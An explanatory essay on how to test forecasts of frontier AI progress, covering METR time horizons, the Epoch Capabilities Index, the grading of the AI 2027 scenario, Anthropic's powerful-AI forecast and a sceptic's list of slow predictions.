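# Will frontier AI progress be slower than its proponents expect, and how can such forecasts be tested?

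## What is being forecast and how it is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Most forecasters expect it to keep improving but disagree about how fast. Proponents of fast progress expect AI to automate AI research and to match or surpass human ability within a few years. The most common reply is that AI will improve, but more slowly than proponents expect.

Legislators, safety researchers and investors all make decisions that depend on how fast AI will progress. Requirements for independent audits of AI are taking shape in state laws, in agreements with the White House and in Congress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and a legislator who expects AI to run its own research in 2027 has to act sooner than one who expects that in 2045. Safety researchers have to choose between projects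 that will produce useful results in one year and those that will take ten. The Indian Express reported that hundreds of billions of dollars had gone into data centres and chips in the hope that the upward trend in one chart of AI progress would continue.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the two sides disagree mostly about how to read the history of technology, and less about the machines themselves. The disagreements they identify include the time frame of a prediction and the shape of the curve it assumes. A forecaster can put numbers on both, so that events can prove the forecast wrong.

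### Four meanings of "slower"

A slow forecast is a forecast that progress, or its effects, will come later or at a lower rate than proponents expect. People use the word "slower" for at least four different claims:

- A lower rate of improvement. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that the length of software task AI can handle, then growing about tenfold a year, would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.
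- A later date for a milestone. In November 2026 the blog post *Quickly, There’s No Time* put the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the forecasters it answered thought 2027 likely.
- A lower final ceiling. Many technologies grow fast and then level off, and a forecaster may expect AI to flatten out below the best human experts.
- A longer delay between ability and economic effect. Companies may hesitate to hand work over to models that can already do it, the theme of the newsletter essay *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

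A forecast can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. Suppose a proponent and a critic agree that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, but the critic thinks today's true level is ten times lower. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the critic expects every milestone about a year later than the proponent does. If the critic is right about the level, the milestones will come late even though AI improves at the rate the proponent predicted. AI might also pass every test on schedule while firms take a decade to reorganise around it. Someone who had predicted small effects on national output because firms reorganise slowly would then be right, but it would have been a mistake to predict weak AI for the same reason.

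Ceilings are the hardest of the four to test early, because a curve that will later flatten looks like steady exponential growth while it is still rising. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting such curves to its data, since small differences in the early points produce very different ceilings. A forecaster who expects a plateau therefore has to say at what level and by when, because continued growth alone cannot refute the claim that progress will eventually level off.

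### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

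The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One task of about an hour was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of eight hours was to make a financial simulation much faster. To measure these lengths, the researchers timed skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose times the researchers had to estimate themselves.

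Next they ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each, and recorded how often each agent succeeded. An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it use tools. Success falls as tasks get longer, and for each agent the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to that fall:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and fitting the curve gives $h$ and $\beta$ for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which $p$ is 0.8, and how much shorter depends on $\beta$, the steepness of the curve. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours might therefore have an 80% horizon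 of one hour. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it would also give that agent a 20% chance of success on 25-hour tasks.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds, while o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers trust this doubling time more than the horizon of any one model, because if the tasks were unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long but the doubling time would hardly change.

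A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours; the AI usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

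The measure also leaves a lot out. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. The human times come from people new to the project, and when repairing METR's own code, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The tasks are self-contained, a program scores them, and none requires working with other people. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these and other faults, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

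A more technical problem arose in early 2026. To find where an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, researchers can tell that its horizon is long but can put hardly any upper limit on it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or dropping a single task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20. By May, METR had put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

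The obvious remedy is to use harder tasks, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and it may be hard to find a tester who can spare a month. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a suite with much longer tasks. Most of the human times for those tasks are estimates, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes. The suite therefore again includes tasks that models fail, but the length of those tasks is less certain.

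### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It becomes less useful for measuring progress once models are good enough that their scores bunch up near the top. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but frontier models then stayed between 88% and 93%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A harder test can replace it, but a score of 40% on the new test is not directly comparable with 90% on the old one.

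The research group Epoch AI deals with this by putting many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. If enough students took both papers, their results show which was harder. Models that have scores on several benchmarks do the same job. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

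$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which is its ECI score. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates all three together for every model and benchmark, using only the benchmark scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives a 90% interval for every other model.

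A benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, then a record. The formula predicts that a model at 174 would score about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is no longer useful for comparing the best models, though WeirdML still is, slightly.

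By September 2026, the index drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch adjusts scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and uses the best result when a model has been run in several settings. The index therefore describes the upper end of what a model can do, regardless of the running cost.

Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value on its own an abstract number. A score of 174, for example, does not correspond to any particular length of task or job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five ECI points go with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. But METR's time horizons are one of the index's 59 inputs, so agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it looks. Two models with the same ECI score may also differ widely, with one strong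 in mathematics and the other in operating software. Epoch therefore publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, according to its *Overview*.

### Benchmarks and real work

In late 2026, the two measures and a test on real work gave quite different pictures of frontier models. Faisal reports that on METR's enlarged suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two and four other models tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

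OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures from inside a company. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% on those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. The latest figures suggest a 50% horizon of about two to four hours or shorter for this work, less than a tenth of the working-week horizon on METR's suite, though the comparison is rough because the two organisations estimate human times differently. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

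This gap has several causes. A model starts without the knowledge that staff have of their own code and colleagues. Real tasks are often vague, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. AI companies can also train models directly on tasks that a program can grade, and benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

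According to METR's note on limits, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and measuring a 99% horizon would require a much larger and cleaner set of tasks. So a 50% horizon of a week does not mean that a manager can delegate a week's work without checking it.

The forecast "AI will do month-long software projects by 2028" could come true on METR's suite even if AI can't do such projects in any office. A forecaster who hasn't said which was meant can claim success either way.

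### Dates and probabilities

The public hears most forecasts as a single year, but forecasters usually assign probabilities to many possible years. Percentiles summarize this probability distribution. A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, and the 50th percentile is called the median.

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give the end of 2032 as their median date for a milestone, meaning that they see even odds of it coming by then. Anna's 10th percentile is the end of 2028 and her 90th is the end of 2050, so she sees one chance in ten that the milestone comes by the end of 2028 and one in ten that it comes after 2050 or never. Ben's 10th and 90th percentiles are the ends of 2030 and 2035. A government that believes Anna should prepare for the milestone to come by the end of 2028, while one that believes Ben has less reason to. If 2035 ends without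 the milestone, Ben will be badly surprised, and Anna much less so, because she gave a long wait a higher probability.

Distributions for AI milestones are often skewed like Anna's, because a milestone can arrive decades later than expected but not earlier than today. Small assumptions stretch them further. In a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, one parameter controls how the effort required changes with each further doubling of the time horizon. According to METR's note, varying it can move the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

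Some forecasters publish ranges. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and found that it reaches a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives her January forecast of the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

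Giving a forecast as a range also makes it possible to measure how wrong it was. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, AI working alone would be good enough at research for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a METR report that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. The most aggressive of the group's August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

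## What proponents predicted: AI 2027 and Anthropic's 2027 forecast

Anyone who says that AI will progress more slowly than its proponents expect has to specify what those proponents predicted. Two forecasts of fast progress from the spring of 2025 can serve as a baseline because they gave dates: the scenario *AI 2027* and Anthropic's forecast that "powerful AI" would emerge by early 2027.

### The AI 2027 scenario

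*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 onwards. It includes many numbers so that readers can check it later. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he had written a scenario that anticipated export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. For *AI 2027*, he and his four co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

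In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI agents at first look impressive in demonstrations but often fail in practice. AI automates much coding in early 2026. In March 2027, the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the best human engineer at an AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. By the middle of that year, AI agents do most of OpenBrain's research and development, and progress is ten times as fast as it would be without them. The agents help create a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows before the end of 2027.

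*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its five authors expected. Scott Alexander, one of the five, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that the others' medians fell in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means about a one-in-five chance that events go at least that fast. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one. The modal year can come well before the median. For example, a forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year slightly less can still put more than half of the probability after 2028.

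When the authors published *AI 2027*, their central expectation was that progress would be slower than the scenario described. After Taylor Lunt responded with slower predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of the authors replied that the whole team agreed timelines were longer than 2027, and asked for Lunt's median.

### The timelines model and its critics

With the scenario, the group published a forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. One of the forecast's two models extended the time-horizon trend. METR published that trend in March 2025, when the scenario was almost finished, so the trend did not set the scenario's dates. In extending it, the forecasters allowed for the faster doubling of 2024 and 2025, about every four months, and for AI speeding up research before it could replace engineers. They also gave some probability to each doubling taking less time than the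 last.

The case for a rising rate is that long tasks have a lot in common. Someone who can complete a six-month project can probably complete a twelve-month one with few new skills, so later doublings of task length may require less improvement than the early ones did.

The pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the model in 2025. It made two connected complaints: the choice of curve largely decided the answer, and the starting point hardly affected it. Some arithmetic shows why. Let the first doubling take $D$ months and let each later one take a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

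$$T_n = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

months, which is always less than $D/(1-r)$. If $D$ is 4.5 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so that $r$ is 0.9, that limit is 45 months. By then the time horizon is infinite, however short it was at the start.

Suppose AI can now do 15-minute tasks, and a superhuman coder must be able to do tasks that take one working month (167 hours). On this curve, AI reaches that level in about 28 months. If AI can do only 15-second tasks today, it takes 36 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same starting points give 42 and 69 months. A sixty-fold error in estimating AI's current ability therefore changes the forecast by eight months on this curve, and by more than two years with a constant doubling time.

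Tracking the doubling time could correct a forecast of this kind, because the doubling time has to keep shrinking if the curve is right. Better measurements of what AI can do today will do little to correct the forecast. The doubling time has shrunk from about seven months to about 3.6 months, but a single switch to a faster constant rate would look much the same so far.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland admitted several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They pointed out that they had assigned probability to both the exponential and superexponential curves, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They initially thought the critique would not move their median much, but later said the resulting changes plausibly would.

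By December, AI Futures Project had rebuilt the model. The new version, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, while titotal had stressed a different fault. The new forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve, since changing a single parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

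The first model's forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain errors that nobody had found yet. In August 2026, he wrote in the AI Futures Project update that 2030 now looked more right.

That update also changed how the group forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called their method's dependence on time horizons a huge weakness, partly because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. They turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. This milestone, slightly weaker than the superhuman coder, is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software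 engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Under these estimates, uplift minus one grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

The weakest input is the present-day uplift. METR had measured it at 1.04 to 1.2, but thought its study was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Varying the curve parameter produces a wider spread.

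### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo began to grade their own scenario. They compared actual with predicted progress on each measure and expressed the result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, they found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

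That average covers very different results:

- Benchmarks were behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the authors had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
- Revenue was slightly ahead. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- Valuation was late. The scenario had a $500 billion AI company in June 2025, and OpenAI got there in October.
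- METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Compared with the curve that the authors had originally drawn for the public, which contained an error, the multiplier was 0.66.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories so that predictions about computing power, which made up 7 of the 15, would not dominate. This gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

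The speed-up of AI research by AI itself, which drives everything in the scenario after March 2027, received a multiplier of only 17%. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important component and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so it had grown at roughly the rate they predicted but from a lower starting point. If so, the scenario's milestones would all come late by the same amount. However, nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the grade is based on comparing one educated guess with another.

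By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented that revenue had by then moved further ahead of the scenario. But the authors had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two grades cover different sets of predictions, which may account for some of the rise.

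The largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI, which they had measured with a survey that showed no increase. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo wondered whether it belonged in the grade, since public attention does not affect how fast AI improves. That is a fair reason to leave it out, but it would have been more convincing before the result was known.

The parts of the story without numbers were fairly accurate. The authors judged their section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the mid-2026 section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power. The authors found no sign of this. They had also written that OpenBrain's security was good enough to keep out criminal hacking groups, but they doubted that Anthropic's or OpenAI's was.

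The grades are used to update the forecasts. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his August forecast one month earlier based on this calculation.

### How the authors' medians moved

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group started writing and 2028 when they published. During 2025 it moved to 2029, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that was the most conservative contributor to the original timelines forecast. A year later, FutureSearch found many of the scenario's details uncomfortably close to what had happened and was revising its own dates.

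The medians reversed direction in spring 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

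In August Lifland and colleagues gave these percentiles for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians were about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles were 40 years apart, so a long wait would count against Kokotajlo far more than against Lifland. The group also now assumes in its forecasts that AI will be developed as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date will no longer count against the group if companies or governments deliberately slow AI down.

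Less than three months later, the dates moved again. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated a speed-up at Anthropic that was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had meanwhile published a much wider range of dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*: a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Anyone who predicts slower progress than the co-authors do therefore has to specify whose forecast they mean and which month it dates from.

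### When the sceptics' expectations part from the scenario

The post *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario with events in the autumn of 2025 and found that its predictions for August had come true in September. In a reply, a reader who half accepted the label of hardcore sceptic said this did not impress him, because on the technical side he expected roughly the same things as the scenario until the start of 2027. He could even imagine AI making research 1.5 times as fast, though he wasn't sure of it.

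He began to disagree with the scenario at a model called Agent-2. It is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, and as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing which ones are worth running. It triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. As he read the scenario, humans still help with AI research at that point but are no longer necessary. He thought no trend supported this jump, and he mostly expected it not to happen.

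The earlier years can then provide only weak evidence for either view, as a likelihood ratio shows. This ratio is the probability of the observed outcome under one view divided by its probability under a rival view. Suppose the authors had given a 60% chance to events going roughly as they did up to the end of 2026, and the sceptic 55%. The ratio is about 1.09, so someone who started with even odds between the two views should now favour the authors by about 52 to 48.

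A grade given before 2027 shows how well AI 2027 predicted 2025 and 2026, but it is weak evidence about whether Agent-2 or anything like it will follow. Extending the pace to later dates has the same problem, because "75% as fast" gives a date for the Automated Coder only if the rest of the scenario happens.

Second Thoughts first said, more strongly, that the view that AI will improve itself explosively and the view that things are more complicated do not diverge until AI is very advanced. Lifland objected that this would mean there would be no evidence before then. He expected a good deal, but worried that people would not update their views because none of it would be obvious. The author agreed and softened the sentence.

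The speed-up of AI research is the best candidate for such early evidence, since the two views disagree about where it leads. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated the speed-up at a factor of about 1.7. This is more than the sceptic was sure of and close to what he could imagine, but it falls short of the step he doubted. The estimate favours the scenario, and would favour it more strongly if METR's figure were less uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

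### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House, in its recommendations on AI policy, that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined that forecast in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He knew of no other AI company with an official date, and he gave Anthropic some credit for having one.

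The definition of powerful AI comes from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a remote worker can do with a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Millions of copies can run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Greenblatt turned this forecast into three abilities to look for. The AI could do AI research and development with almost no human help. In most scientific fields, it could do nearly all the remote research work at any given company. It could also do the great majority of remote white-collar jobs, although there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once. He read "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year. If AI clearly can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as false.

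Anthropic did not attach a probability to its forecast, and its wording varied. In the blog post about the recommendations it wrote "we expect", but in the document itself it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed that the company meant about 50%. His own estimate was 6%, though he thought powerful AI was more likely than not to arrive within ten years.

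A forecast that nobody can check until July 2027 is not much use before then, so Greenblatt worked out what should be visible earlier if Anthropic was right. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, compressed it to about 60% of its length so that it ended in March 2027, and read off the intermediate steps:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
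| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not a useful measure any more | Does practically all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Does practically all AI research and development |
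| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress about three to four times slower than this, so December 2026 would look like the row for March. His main reason was the METR trend, which pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. He also expected AI to take a long time to gain the last few skills that full automation requires. And engineers who worked ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. He thought that even if AI did all the engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not.

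### The intermediate signs in December 2026

Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. Greenblatt believed the 90% forecast had not come true on time. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. The second forecast was therefore met at Anthropic, but Greenblatt had already argued that the share of code is a poor measure. AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code in the autumn of 2025, when employees estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

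Also in January, Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months. With a month of that period left, the evidence from other companies is against his prediction. OpenAI's agents succeeded at about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

On task length, AI has exceeded Greenblatt's expectation but fallen short of the timeline he drew up for Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's suite was about 40 hours, or a working week, compared with the 16 hours implied by the old trend. Greenblatt halved METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks, which would give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 20 hours, or two and a half working days. That falls between the March and June 2026 entries in his timeline, and OpenAI's figures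 would put it lower. The September entry required tasks of many months.

He had said in advance that, after a result like this, he would move his forecast earlier and Anthropic should probably move its forecast later.

The speed-up of engineers is harder to place in the table. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in April 2026, which would put the company ahead of the table. Greenblatt's private estimate, which the AI Futures Project quoted in August, was 1.7 for all AI research labour, close to the row for March. The November estimate that AI was making progress itself 1.7 times as fast implies a much larger speed-up of engineers. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, engineers have to work about ten times as fast for progress to speed up that much, and he had given only a 15% chance that their speed-up would exceed tenfold by the end of 2026. Either AI was helping with much more than engineering,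 or one of these numbers is wrong.

Amodei's definition also gave examples of what powerful AI should be able to do, such as prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. AI has met some of these examples and missed others. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* covered the proof and also called AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

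The forecast stays open until July 2027. Even then, outsiders may not be able to settle it promptly, because a company could keep its best system private for a while. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If those odds are right, Greenblatt could well declare Anthropic's forecast false in July, and most of what it described could well arrive by December.

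## A list of slow predictions for 2027, and why "slower than AI 2027" tests little

Taylor Lunt, a programmer in Canada, read *AI 2027* in 2025 and thought it was very inaccurate. He imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, then realised that this wouldn't count unless he recorded his own predictions first. He published more than twenty of them in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the comments, and the three needed several rounds of replies to work out what they disagreed about.

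### Shallow and deep thinking

Most of the list denies something that happens in the scenario. Among Lunt's predictions for the end of 2027 were:

- AI will not fully automate AI research, outperform most AI researchers or coders, or improve itself in any meaningful way.
- It will not substantially speed up software projects. In particular, nobody will be making games of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027.
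- Language models will still make mistakes that no five-year-old would make, and people will broadly acknowledge that the models are reaching a plateau.
- AI will not tell funny new jokes, write clever prose or produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident.
- Humanoid robots will be useful only in demonstrations, and a car still won't drive well enough that its owner never has to.
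- None of the scenario's political drama will happen, such as Chinese spies stealing a model or a president seriously discussing nationalisation.

He also predicted that AI would stay on task for much longer and beat a wide variety of video games it had not played before, and that the market for AI companions would at least double.

Lunt expected a plateau mainly because he thought language models could do shallow thinking but were no good at deep thinking. Shallow thinking applies insights one already has, and includes long calculations. Deep thinking produces new insights, often unconsciously, and Lunt thought clever jokes, good business ideas and scientific discoveries came from it. He thought about 90% of human thought was shallow, which would explain how language models had come so far without being good at deep thinking.

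In a follow-up, *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, Lunt described deep thinking as a search through a vast number of possibilities. There are at least $10^{120}$ games of chess, but only about $10^{40}$ if the players avoid obvious blunders. Finding the rules of thumb that shrink the search takes the most computation. Training AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, took 10 to 100 billion times as much computation as it uses to play one game. Lunt compared language models to the trained program because they can apply what they learned in training but can't carry out a new search on that scale for each new problem.

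He guesses very roughly that an AI that could do so would need at least a million times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, the computing power available to AI grows 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take $\ln 10^6 / \ln 2.25 \approx 17$ years, until the early 2040s.

### What a transformer keeps

Lunt also argued from the design of the models. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can take only 96 steps before it has to produce the next token, a word or piece of a word. He wrote that the model loses its working memory after each token. He compared the model to a person who can think for ten seconds, has to write down one word, and then forgets everything else.

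Several commenters pointed out that transformers, the networks behind language models, don't work like this. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list up through its layers. Each layer first gathers information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then processes the result in a feed-forward step. The attention step in layer 41 can use what layer 40 produced for every earlier token, because the software stores that information in the KV cache. So a useful result computed in layer 40 for one token is available in layer 41 for every later token.

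Lunt then narrowed his claim. In the feed-forward step, GPT-3 expands its list to 49,152 numbers before compressing it again, and later tokens have access only to the compressed version. A weak signal that a text is about politics might get lost in the compression, so the model would have to recompute it at the next word. One commenter answered that the feed-forward step is only a layer or two deep and that its inputs remain available, so the model can redo the work with little computation. Lunt conceded that the problem might be small, and said that he had only a lay understanding of the details and that his main points did not depend on them.

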